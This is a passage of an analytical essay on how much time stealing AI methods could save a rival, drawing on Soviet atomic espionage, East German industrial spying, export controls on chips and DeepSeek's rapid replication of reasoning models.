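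The catch-up estimates also limit how much time a theft could save. If the compute needed to match a given model falls 20-fold a year, a rival with a fifth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about six months without adding chips, so a theft could save no more than that. This assumes that the rival is as efficient as the best followers, some of which may have reached that efficiency by distilling the leader's models.

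The example leaves out several things that would change the answer. A real thief rarely gets everything, and needs time to understand and test what it has. Progress also comes in steps, because a large training run can take months. A method that arrives a week after a run starts may have to wait for the next one, while one that arrives a week before could save more time than average. The calculation also covers only the time needed to reach the leader's position on the day of the theft, and the leader will keep advancing in the meantime.

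### Methods that work best at large scale

The calculation also assumes that a method is worth the same to both developers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tested many of the improvements since 2012 on small language models, removing them one at a time to see how much more compute the model needed. Together, these improvements made training less than ten times as efficient, and most contributed less than a factor of two each. The 2024 study had implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold.

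The researchers found most of the missing gain by looking at how it changes with scale. The transformer, which replaced an older architecture called the LSTM, was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. The gain from "Chinchilla" scaling, which showed developers that their models were too large for the amount of data they used, also grows with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, the researchers estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. These two changes accounted for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

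A smaller developer gains less from methods like these. According to their extrapolation, progress since 2012 amounts to a 3,360-fold gain at the scale of a large 2023 model but only about a 20-fold gain with roughly a millionth of the compute. If the gain shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold cut in compute, a rival with a fifth of the leader's compute gets a little over half the leader's gain. That is a modest disadvantage, and only developers with far less compute would find such a method almost worthless.

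The finding also affects how much of the measured progress a rival could steal. Both the transformer and the Chinchilla result are public. If much of the yearly gain comes from running known methods at ever larger scale, the rival already has those methods and needs only the compute. A leader whose efficiency has tripled in a year may then have much less than a threefold advantage in secrets. If so, the five months in the example is an overestimate.

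The evidence has weaknesses, though. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights and extrapolated to models that used around 100,000 times as much compute or more. They covered methods only up to 2023, before developers put so much effort into reasoning, and did not test data selection themselves. Patel and Han found that data was the larger source of gains, at least in small models. Better ways of filtering data are also methods, and an employee could take the filtering code, but copying an enormous finished dataset would be harder to hide.

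### Compute for experiments and for users

Developers also need compute to find out which methods work, and this makes theft more valuable. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that University of Chicago researchers reviewed past advances and found that the most important ones had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Small experiments can be misleading. A method that only works at scale may look unimpressive in a small test, and Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

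A thief can skip much of this work. If the leader tried 50 ideas at large scale and kept three, a rival that stole a list of the three could save most of the compute needed to test the other 47 and use it to train its next model. A developer with few chips benefits most, because it could never have run all the experiments itself. This saving helps more than the Soviets' saving on separation plants did, because chips not needed for experiments can be used for the final training run, whereas a diffusion plant could not make plutonium.

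The five months in the example don't include this saving, only the efficiency of the stolen methods. There is no good public estimate of its size. Whether the saving outweighs the disadvantage of having fewer chips would depend on how much of its compute the rival had been spending on experiments.

Serving users also takes compute. A company with hundreds of millions of users may have far more chips than a competitor without having proportionally more free for training. Stolen techniques for running models with less compute could free some of the rival's chips. Other techniques improve models but increase the compute needed to run them. Reasoning models need substantially more, for example, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to them was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A rival that stole such a technique might be able to build a better model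 without being able to offer it to many people.

The compute available to run models also matters for research. Tadepalli studies a situation in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research, so the number of automated researchers depends on that compute. He argues that numbers don't make up for lack of ability, and that perhaps no number of first-year students could do the work of one outstanding researcher. Effective compute treats all gains as interchangeable, so it may overstate what a large amount of computation can do.

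### Buying, renting and restricting chips

The Soviet Union could not buy a reactor and got hardly any uranium from the United States, but AI chips are commercial products. A company can buy them, rent them from a data center abroad, or get them through smugglers. It can also use more chips of a less advanced kind, spending more on electricity and engineering. Smuggling is more useful for experiments than for the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips working together. But a rival short of chips seldom has to wait for the whole supply, as Kurchatov did for uranium.

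Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China to slow the growth of China's computing capacity. It has revised the rules several times. A country's total computing capacity is only a rough guide to the restrictions' effect, because its chips are divided among many companies and uses, and each developer is limited by the number it can bring together for one project.

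Such restrictions also change the value of a theft. The next table covers the same rival, with a fifth of the leader's compute and methods a year behind. Methods still improve threefold a year, but the table compares different growth rates for the rival's compute. The rival's target is the leader's position on the day of the theft.

| Rival's compute grows per year | Months to target without theft | Months to target with theft | Months saved |
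|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 2-fold | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| Not at all | 30 | 18 | 12 |

If controls stopped the rival's compute from growing, the rival would need 18 months to reach the target even with all the stolen methods. That is longer than it would have needed without a theft if its compute had kept growing fivefold. Compute therefore limits what theft can achieve, and a government that wants to keep its lead has good reason to care about chips. Mertens and colleagues similarly conclude from their data that a company or country is unlikely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

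But the theft saves more time when chips are scarce. A rival whose compute is growing quickly would soon have made up for its inferior methods, while one with a fixed supply of chips can advance only by improving its methods. In the last row, stealing a year's worth of methods saves a full year. This has the same effect as tripling the rival's chips, so to cancel the gain, export controls would have to remove two-thirds of the rival's chips.

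Ordinary progress in methods weakens the controls in the same way, but more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022. If methods became three times as efficient each year, about 1,000 would have been enough two years later. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), if such progress continued, governments that monitor large training runs would have to keep lowering the threshold at which they step in, and dangerous models might eventually need too little compute for monitoring to be feasible.

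How much this matters depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to stay ahead, better methods help the leader too, and its larger supply of chips remains an advantage. If the aim is to keep anyone else from reaching a particular dangerous capability, the leader's own progress does not prevent that. The controls can only delay others from reaching it, and every leaked method shortens the delay.

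*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds a precedent in the Western attempt to control the world's uranium supply. The poor ore left to the Soviets was better suited to making plutonium than to enriching uranium-235 for a simpler bomb, and the spies supplied the implosion design that a plutonium bomb needed. The essay suggests that limits on materials and limits on information may therefore reinforce each other. The figures in the table fit that suggestion, since a leaked method is worth more when chips are scarcer.

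The essay also suggests that if trade in chips becomes more restricted, spies may turn to the engineering and industrial processes needed to make them. Some of the files Linwei Ding took from Google described its AI chips. Such information would help a rival increase its compute rather than make better use of what it had, much as a report on reactors could have helped the Soviets produce plutonium sooner. The benefit would take longer to arrive, because the rival would still have to build or equip the factories.

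## Absorptive capacity: the skill needed to use stolen knowledge

A company with plenty of chips may still fail to get a stolen method working because its engineers don't understand it well enough. Such a company lacks absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal, in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), define as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. Their main claim is that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects.

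Some of the evidence for absorptive capacity comes from psychology. People learn new material more easily when they can connect it to something they know. In one experiment, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. People need long practice on related problems, not just a quick introduction to a subject. Firms get this background mainly by doing their own research, but also from manufacturing experience and staff training. A firm that neglects a field early may therefore find it hard to enter later.

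Absorptive capacity, the skill a thief needs to use stolen knowledge, is different from industrial capacity. In 1943 Kurchatov could understand the reports from America, but he had almost no uranium. Absorptive capacity is also different from tacit knowledge, the skill that people have but have not written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy in documents or computer files. A spy can photograph explicit knowledge, but the victim's tacit knowledge stays with the people who have it. The thief's absorptive capacity determines how much of the missing skill he can supply himself.

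### What Soviet physicists already knew

Much of the evidence on prewar Soviet physics was available in American libraries. Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish, working for RAND, read the Soviet scientific journals in the Library of Congress and found that Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 was as advanced as any other country's. Time magazine reported this finding after the study was declassified.

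American and Soviet physicists had worked on the same questions. A chain reaction is possible only if each splitting nucleus releases more than one neutron on average. American physicists estimated between one and three, and Soviet physicists between two and four. The figure for uranium-235 is about two and a half. Flerov and Petrzhak discovered that uranium can split on its own, which American experimenters had failed to find for some time. The two worked in the Moscow subway to shield their experiment from cosmic rays. Soviet institutes were also building two more cyclotrons, one of which would have been three times as powerful as the world's largest, at Berkeley, if the war had not intervened.

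Journals are good evidence of what Soviet physicists understood, but not of whether Soviet industry could make pure graphite or uranium metal. Ruggles and Kramish gave too little weight to those industrial problems when they suggested that the West should perhaps have been surprised that the Soviets took so long to build a bomb.

Holloway argues in Carnegie Quarterly that the Soviets could use the intelligence because their scientists were already so advanced. The way Kurchatov found the plutonium route fits this explanation. An intelligence officer could have missed the importance of the stolen remark about a "uranium pile", but Kurchatov recognized what it meant for a bomb.

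Soviet skill was uneven, though. Chemists at the Radium Institute in Leningrad, the center of a strong Soviet school of radiochemistry, developed the process for extracting plutonium. But according to Brisch, nobody at Sarov had worked with explosives before. So the physicists who received Fuchs's description of implosion could follow the theory at once but had to learn the experimental techniques from scratch.

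An organization with skilled people can also use outside information badly. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", who follow developments elsewhere and translate them for their colleagues. Kurchatov did this for the Soviet project when he passed off stolen results as his own suggestions. It worked because his colleagues were good enough physicists to develop a hint into a result. But Cohen and Levinthal warn against relying on a single gatekeeper when a technology is changing quickly and nobody can predict who will need a piece of information. A firm should then expose many of its people to outside ideas. Beria let very few people read the stolen papers, so an engineer in the Urals could struggle with a problem whose solution was in a safe in Moscow. An AI company that hid stolen methods from most of its own researchers would have the same difficulty.

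### Why the best thieves may gain little

Cohen and Levinthal also conclude from the psychological research that absorptive capacity and creative capacity are quite similar, since both depend on a rich stock of related knowledge. If they are right, the organizations best able to use a stolen method are also the most likely to have soon invented it themselves.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the time saved. Suppose three organizations steal the same method, and each needs only that method to finish its project.

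| Organization's skill | Time to develop the method alone | Time to make the stolen method work | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 years | 19 years | 1 year |
| Moderate | 6 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| High | 1 year | 8 months | 4 months |

The least skilled organization gains little because it has to learn nearly everything the inventors knew. The most skilled one uses the method fastest but would soon have had it anyway. Different numbers would change which skill level gains most, but it will often be one in the middle, as long as the least skilled can hardly use the method and the most skilled hardly need it.

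The Soviet Union was probably near that middle in bomb design. Its physicists knew enough to understand the American design and were already working on one of their own, but they had no experience with implosion. This fits a saving of one to two years better than it fits the idea that the spies gave a backward country a bomb it could never have built. It also means that the Soviet scientific ability emphasized by Holloway and the Russian physicists is evidence both for and against the value of the stolen papers.

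### Tacit knowledge and the British bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing nuclear weapons depends crucially on skill embodied in people. If designers stopped work and never trained successors, they say, later generations would have to reinvent much of what had been lost, even if they had the documents. Nuclear weapons would have been "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense.

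The physicists who started Los Alamos underestimated the engineering problems involved in building the bomb. According to an article in The Independent, Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to work on those engineering problems.

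Dennis gives an earlier example in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley published many papers on how its cyclotrons worked, but other laboratories often could not build one until they hired someone who had worked there. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would work.

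The early failures at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, are better evidence that designing a new kind of bomb takes experience than that copying an existing one does. Livermore opened in 1952 and had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet its first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But Livermore's designers were deliberately trying new materials and designs, and they might have succeeded if they had copied a Los Alamos bomb.

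Pakistan is closer to pure copying. According to news reports that Dennis treats with some caution, China gave Pakistan the blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two. He thinks the gift hardly sped up the Pakistani program, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the weapon. But as with the Soviet Union, it is hard to know how long Pakistan would have needed without the blueprints.

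Dennis compares the Soviet Union with Britain, because both learned from Klaus Fuchs. The Soviets had his documents, while the British had Fuchs himself until his arrest in 1950, along with other veterans of Los Alamos, including William Penney, who led the design of the British bomb. If tacit knowledge had been the main obstacle, Britain should have finished well ahead of the Soviet Union, but it tested its first bomb in October 1952, more than three years after the Soviets.

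Britain was also once ahead in research. The Nuclear Museum's history of the British program reports that the Americans' organization and scientific resources greatly impressed British visitors to the United States in 1942. One of them, Michael Perrin, predicted that the Americans would "completely outstrip us". The British lost their lead because they lacked resources, even though they could understand everything the Americans were doing.

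In 1946 an American law cut Britain off from further information. The British government did not decide to build a bomb until January 1947, and its first reactor for making plutonium started in October 1950, more than two years after the Soviet one. So Britain, like the Soviet Union, had to wait for plutonium. Its experienced designers could have saved it a great deal of work without bringing its first bomb test forward.

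The British case is therefore strong evidence that skill alone cannot produce a bomb quickly, but weak evidence about how much skill matters to a country that has the fissile material. Dennis also points out that the British developed a slightly different implosion device from the American one. They worried that the American bomb might arm itself by accident, and they had trouble with the American practice of assembling the weapon in flight. Even people who had worked at Los Alamos had to redo some of the work.

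Dennis says the Soviets, too, had to reinvent the Americans' tacit knowledge, and that building their nuclear industry took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. But the shortage of uranium explains much of that time. He is probably right in his more modest general conclusion that a program without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to be stopped by the lack of it.

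### What East Germany gained from industrial espionage

Economists can study the effect of espionage on productivity more systematically than historians can study a single bomb project. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) examined East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service collected technical secrets in the West for decades. They estimate that without this espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War.

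*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method in detail, though some estimates changed before publication. The main source is a database in which the Stasi, the East German secret police, recorded nearly 190,000 pieces of scientific and technical information from its informants between 1968 and 1989. Each entry has a date, a source and keywords. The researchers used the keywords to assign the information to 16 branches of industry, such as chemicals, machine building and electronics.

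They then compared total factor productivity, which is how much a branch produces from a given amount of labor and capital, in the same branches in East and West Germany. For each branch, they tested whether the gap between the two countries narrowed over the three years after a larger inflow of stolen information. They controlled for the initial gap, for differences in patenting (a proxy for each country's own research), and for lasting differences between branches. In the 2017 version, an increase in information of one standard deviation, a typical difference in the data, was associated with a gap 6.9 percentage points smaller.

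The Stasi chose where to spy, which could bias the estimate. Espionage would look more useful than it was if the Stasi concentrated on branches that were about to catch up anyway, and less useful if it concentrated on branches that were falling behind. To address this, the researchers looked at branches that lost information when productive informants suddenly stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired or lost their jobs. The Stasi probably had not planned these losses. The estimated benefit of espionage was larger by this method than in the main analysis, though the difference was not statistically significant.

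They also checked whether the information seemed to help 18 other developed countries that never received it. If it had, something other than espionage would have explained the result. They found no significant benefit for any of these countries.

The study found that the gains were largest in branches where East Germany was already close to the West German level. In the 2017 version, the estimated effect was about 12 times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps as in the quarter with the largest, where it was not distinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that East German engineers in the more advanced branches were better able to use what they received.

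This finding fits the lower half of the example above, in which a moderately skilled organization gains more than an unskilled one. It is weak evidence about highly skilled thieves, because most East German industry was far behind. The researchers put East German productivity in 1989 at about 35 percent of West Germany's. The explanation is also an inference, because backward branches may have lacked modern machines and good materials as well as skill, and the study cannot fully separate their effects.

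Most of the benefit also came from a small part of the information. Stasi evaluators gave their highest grade to only 2.8 percent of the items they assessed, and these had by far the largest estimated effect on productivity. Most of the rest had no measurable benefit. The results by grade are not entirely consistent, since items with low grades also appeared to help. Still, they suggest that the number of pages or files is a poor measure of a theft. Someone also has to recognize the few important items, which is the first part of Cohen and Levinthal's definition.

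Companies with some expertise could help by asking for what they needed. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics company, applied to the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered samples and manufacturing information in 1988. The Stasi worked so closely with the company that it opened a branch office there.

Espionage seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Branches of industry that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents afterwards. Cohen and Levinthal argue that firms acquire absorptive capacity largely by doing research, so a country that steals instead may gain for a few years and then find the next round of secrets harder to use. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whom Glitz and Meyersson cite, considered the Stasi's technical espionage a failure partly for this reason.

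Electronics gives some support to both views. It was by far the Stasi's most important target, accounting for about two-thirds of the items that the researchers could assign to a branch. The theft slowed East Germany's decline relative to West Germany, but East Germany still fell further behind in this fast-moving industry. In 1989 West German productivity in the branch was about five times East Germany's, and the researchers estimate that without espionage the ratio would have been more than six and a half.

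The published estimate of 13.3 percent is uncertain. The corresponding estimate in the 2017 version was only about 6 percent, and the study has fewer independent observations than the size of its database would lead one to expect, because it covers 16 branches and its three-year periods overlap. A gain in productivity also does not translate directly into time saved. But stolen information helped more where the gap was small, and this result appears in both versions.

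### Whether copying has become harder

A recent study of American companies, *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025), found less benefit to the thieves. It covered 164 publicly known incidents, 80 percent of them to China's benefit. Within five years of a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40 percent. Firms where the attempted theft failed saw no such decline. Over ten years, American exports in the affected industries fell by 60 percent, but Chinese exports had no net gain. The researchers infer that Chinese firms could not take full advantage of what they had stolen.

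Lack of absorptive capacity could explain this, but there are other possible explanations. A Chinese firm might have used the stolen technology to sell more at home, which would not show up in exports. The losses are also surprisingly large for one theft per industry, so other changes in these industries may have contributed. The study is a draft, and its cases range from semiconductors to the pricing of lawn sprinklers. Still, it suggests that a theft can hurt the victim more than it helps the thief.

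Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that advanced weapons have become harder to copy because they are much more complex. Before the First World War, Germany soon learned to build battleships like Britain's *Dreadnought*. China has had much more trouble matching the American F-22 fighter, especially its engines, despite extensive cyber espionage. A modern fighter has thousands of parts and a great deal of software, and engineers learn to make them work together mostly through long experience. On this view, the absorptive capacity a thief needs has grown faster than the supply of stolen files.

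There are good objections to this argument. The theft may have saved time even though copying took a long time, because China might have needed longer without it. A rival also may not need an equal aircraft if it can threaten the original with missiles. And the fighter is a demanding test of what theft can achieve, because a jet engine depends on metals and manufacturing processes that drawings only partly describe.

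Some of the argument applies to AI, because a frontier training run also combines many parts, including data, code and thousands of chips, and a small error in one can spoil the result. But a thief can copy software exactly and run it without first learning a manufacturing skill such as casting turbine blades. An engineer who makes a mistake can usually try again on a small scale within hours or days. AI is therefore probably easier to copy than a fighter jet for anyone who has suitable chips, although the final training run is too expensive to repeat many times.

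### How quickly AI developers rebuild each other's methods

Reasoning models are the best-known test of absorptive capacity among AI developers. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. It also disclosed that performance improved when the model spent longer reasoning. It did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

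In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on DeepSeek's own tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published the weights and a paper describing the training. Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced its own reasoning model the same day. Both companies had comparable models about four months after OpenAI announced o1.

DeepSeek could move so fast because it had already done related work. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published a reinforcement learning method for mathematical reasoning, which it later used for R1. It also had a strong general model to start from. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's account well, because DeepSeek's own research let it see which parts of OpenAI's announcement mattered. The same research might have led it to a reasoning model without the announcement.

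If DeepSeek had stolen the recipe for o1 on the day OpenAI announced it, it could have released its own reasoning model at most about four months earlier than it did. A theft before the announcement might have saved more time, because DeepSeek would also have learned sooner that the approach worked.

DeepSeek may have had some help with R1, however. If American officials are right that it was distilling American models by then, it may have learned something from their answers. But users could not see o1's full reasoning, so its answers alone could not have given DeepSeek the whole method. The four months are evidence of how quickly DeepSeek could catch up using the sources it had, which may have been faster than it could have managed alone.

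Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a broader measure. Many of the best come from Chinese companies that compete with the American leaders. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That estimate is now a year old, and a single release can change the lag. The estimate also depends on tests that developers may prepare their models for, and some of the followers may have used distillation.

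Still, a lag measured in months leaves less for a thief to gain than the one to two years that the Soviets probably saved. The main exception is a leader's unreleased work. If a company keeps a method or a model secret for six months before anyone outside sees its effects, the real gap is six months longer than the public one, and a spy inside the company can save that time.

The followers in these comparisons are also unusually capable, since they employ experienced researchers and have trained large models before. A country or criminal group without such a team could not have rebuilt o1 in four months from a public announcement. It might gain more from the full recipe than DeepSeek would have, or might be unable to use the recipe at all.

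### Research taste and departing staff

AI researchers often speak of "taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that a good academic adviser hears a student's proposal and within a split second weighs its importance, its difficulty and its place in the history of the field. The essay also cites the researcher Rohin Shah, who reported that advanced doctoral students at Berkeley had much better taste than beginners, and that professors had better taste still.

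Research taste is hard to steal. A spy can steal its results, such as a list of the few methods that worked, but the list doesn't enable the thief to choose the next ones, so he would need new information every few months to keep up. The Soviets faced the same problem, though bomb design changed more slowly, and they solved it by becoming good bomb designers themselves.

How much taste matters between leading companies is uncertain. Shah compared students with professors, who probably differ in experience much more than the best researchers at two competing laboratories do. The essay leaves open whether the world's top researchers have a similar advantage over their closest competitors. If they don't, taste is not a major obstacle for a strong rival. Taste would also matter less if progress came mainly from scaling up known methods rather than choosing new ones.

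The surest way to acquire tacit knowledge is to hire the people who have it, as Tuve did for his cyclotron. An AI researcher who changes employers brings the methods he remembers and the skill to use them. He can also explain why a training run is failing, which a thief can't learn from a stolen file. Hiring may therefore be more useful than theft where people can move freely.

Governments that want tacit knowledge from abroad can try to bring their spies home. According to the essay, this was of limited use to the Soviets, who did not fully trust George Koval or Oscar Seborer after their return. An openly recruited scientist would not face this distrust, but the victim would notice the recruitment much more easily.

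Efforts to stop espionage may push some people to leave. Kao and Tadepalli found that after a theft, the number of Asian scientists at targeted firms fell more than the number of other scientists did. They found no sign that the firms had begun to discriminate, and think the scientists may have chosen to leave. The data don't show whether any joined a foreign competitor. If some did, they took more tacit knowledge than the original thief had.

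Companies can make stolen knowledge harder to use by dividing it up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartments, which let each person see only part of a system, as the main principle for protecting AI methods. A thief with one source then gets only a fragment and has to work out the rest. But strict compartments also keep researchers from discussing their work with each other, so they learn more slowly and the company is less able to combine their ideas.

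### AI agents as a substitute for skill

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, can now write code and run experiments. A thief could have one read stolen code, explain it, adapt it to different chips and look for the cause when a test fails. This is much of the work that a company with weak engineers would once have needed experienced staff to do.

Machines have taken over scarce skills before. Dennis describes how, in the early days of the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built this tacit knowledge into a machine, and laboratory staff now only have to learn how to operate it. An AI agent could take over a wider range of skills, because its developers train it on a great deal of code and technical writing.

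Agents could reduce or increase the time that a theft saves. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop a method alone and six months to make a stolen version work, so that stealing it saves six. If agents halve both times, the theft saves only three months. If they help more with the stolen version, the two times might fall to ten months and two, and the theft would save eight. The second case seems more likely for now, because it is easier to give an agent clear instructions and tests when someone has found a method that works. But the time saved would shrink as agents got better at original research.

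The least skilled thieves have the most to gain from an AI agent that can do the engineering for them. In the earlier example, they saved little time because learning to use the method took almost as long as inventing it. An agent could move them into the middle of the table, where theft saves the most time. They would still need compute for both the agent and the training run, and somebody able to tell whether the agent had succeeded, since an agent can write code that runs without errors but trains a poor model.

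The leaders usually have the best agents first and the most compute to run them on, and a company that provides agents over the internet can watch for suspicious use and cut off access. A thief could avoid this monitoring by using an open-weight agent, which would probably be somewhat weaker, or by stealing the weights of a better one. The Soviets had to train their own people to use Fuchs's papers because they couldn't steal his experience. But someone who stole the weights of an AI agent that was good at research would get some of the skill needed to use other stolen secrets.

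## The time spent checking stolen designs

A rival with enough chips and good engineers still has to decide whether to believe what it has stolen. Soviet physicists could follow Fuchs's account of implosion, but they couldn't be sure it was true. The theft saved them time only if checking the account was faster than inventing the design themselves.

Stolen information may be wrong because the victim planted it or the spy misremembered a number, and important pages may be missing. Even a correct design may not work for the thief if their explosives, metals or machines differ from the inventor's.

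In a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin counts about 1,000 pages of pertinent material from the Manhattan Project, a tenth of the total usually cited. Spies had pulled the papers from the files more or less at random. Some were badly out of date, and all needed translating. Gordin adds that none gave a scale, so the Soviets could not tell how big the factories had to be. That seems too sweeping, since Fuchs's sketch of the bomb included dimensions, though a bomb's dimensions are little help in planning a factory.

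Genuine information can also be wrong, as Teller's design for a hydrogen bomb was. Khariton told Higgins that the people who sent it "did not realise it was all wrong", so proof that Fuchs was loyal to the Soviets would not have exposed the mistake.

### How the Soviets handled the papers

Only Beria and Kurchatov saw all the intelligence, according to *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on Gordin's book. Gordin says that the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could read some of it after signing a promise not to share it. In January 1946, Stalin told Kurchatov to verify the material personally, according to *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II*.

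Kurchatov's habit of passing off stolen results as his own suggestions protected the secret and also allowed his physicists to check those results independently. A physicist who had never seen the American answer could not steer his calculation toward it, so if he arrived at the same number, that was stronger confirmation than a match from someone who had read the stolen paper. Beria could also use the comparison to find out whether his scientists were competent and telling him the truth.

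But the secrecy could also waste most of a theft's value, as it did in the hydrogen bomb program. The designers needed to know how readily deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, fuse with each other. Fuchs handed over measurements of this in March 1948. That June, a group under the physicist Igor Tamm began work on the theory without permission to see the measurements, so its members had to guess that deuterium and tritium fuse no more readily than deuterium does with itself.

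According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, Khariton asked Beria in March 1949 to let Tamm see the figures. Two officials advised against showing him the documents, because this would "familiarize 'extra' people" with them, but agreed to send the numbers without naming the source. Tamm received them on 27 April. The true values were many tens of times higher than the group had assumed, which made one of its designs look far more promising. By then Moscow had held the figures for 13 months, but an American journal had published similar data on 15 April, so the theft saved the group no time.

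This happened after most of the work on RDS-1, so it doesn't show that the first bomb was similarly delayed. But the same men ran both programs under much the same rules, and Khariton's request suggests that the scientists knew the secrecy was slowing their work.

Beria also set up parallel laboratories to check the material. Schweber and Wellerstein write that German scientists formed the core of a separate effort on many aspects of a plutonium bomb. Gordin describes them as a backup in case the Soviet team failed. With one exception, they had no contact with the Soviet scientists. The parallel work took labor and equipment the country could hardly spare, but it need not have delayed the main team, which could carry on while others repeated its work.

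The easiest check was to compare one spy's reports with another's. Fuchs and Hall both described implosion, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains that their agreement reassured the Soviets that the design was not an FBI trick. Comparing two spies in the same laboratory is much less useful for catching an honest mistake, because both may report the same wrong idea. The explosions in New Mexico and at Nagasaki showed that the plutonium bomb worked, but no explosion had tested Teller's hydrogen bomb design.

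### Terletsky's questions to Niels Bohr

In the autumn of 1945 the Soviets tried to check their information with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had not been spying for them. Bohr had advised the Manhattan Project and was now back in Copenhagen. He believed countries should share scientific results, and Beria hoped this would make him talk.

Beria sent the physicist Yakov Terletsky with an intelligence colonel and an interpreter. They claimed to be looking for equipment that the Germans had taken from Soviet institutes. Terletsky met Bohr on 14 and 16 November and asked him 22 questions that Kurchatov and other scientists had prepared.

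*Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* reprints Bohr's answers in translation. He warned Terletsky that he had taken no part in the engineering and had never visited a plant. He confirmed that the Americans separated uranium by diffusion and electromagnetic methods, and that their working reactors used graphite and water cooling. When asked how many neutrons a splitting nucleus releases, he would say only that it was more than two. He had only hearsay about how often the Americans removed plutonium from a reactor.

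Bohr's answers on bomb design could have misled anyone who relied on them. He said that spontaneous fission was rare enough for calculations to ignore, but in plutonium from a reactor it makes a gun-type bomb fizzle. The last question, probably meant to test the reports on implosion, was whether the bomb used compression. Bohr replied that there was no need for it, although the Nagasaki bomb depended on it. He may have misunderstood the question or avoided it.

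The article concludes that the mission obtained "the missing information for the creation of the bomb". The documents don't support this. Most of Bohr's useful answers repeated what the Smyth Report had made public in August, and the spies at Los Alamos had already given a better account of the bomb. Kurchatov's evaluation was more modest. He wrote that Bohr had given definite answers about the main directions of the work, and that the physicist responsible for diffusion was completely satisfied with what Bohr said about separating uranium. He did not claim to have got the physical constants he had asked for. He also proposed that three theorists analyze one of Bohr's remarks, about how efficiently a bomb uses its uranium.

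The mission helped the Soviets confirm the broad choices, and it took little time or labor. According to Goncharov, Terletsky had his orders by 24 October, and Kurchatov's evaluation dates from mid-December. The check took about seven weeks and occupied a handful of people while the rest of the project continued.

Bohr doubted that a much more powerful "superbomb" was realistic, but Goncharov says his doubts did little to persuade the Soviet leaders to dismiss reports of American work on one. His doubts did strengthen their view that they should concentrate on the ordinary atomic bomb first.

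### What the Soviets had to work out again

Khariton told Higgins that the Soviets had sketches of the American bomb but not all the calculations. "We had to repeat all the work done by the Americans," he said, to make sure that it was not disinformation. Wellerstein (2015) also says in *Why spy?* that the Soviets redid all the work independently. He thinks this makes it very hard to quantify the time or effort that espionage saved.

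Soviet scientists repeated calculations, such as how the plutonium would behave when the explosives squeezed it. Physicists also had to repeat measurements of how many neutrons a splitting nucleus releases and how readily nuclei absorb them. The explosives team at Sarov had to measure how its own charges detonated. The Soviets could not learn from stolen figures whether a particular batch of their graphite was pure enough for a reactor.

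The Soviets would have had to do much of this work even if they had trusted every page. A drawing gives the size of a part but may not show how much that size can vary before the implosion becomes uneven. Engineers who haven't done the calculation can't judge which substitutions are safe. Only the extra time the Soviets spent because they distrusted the papers should be subtracted from the time the papers saved, and neither Khariton nor Wellerstein separates it from the rest.

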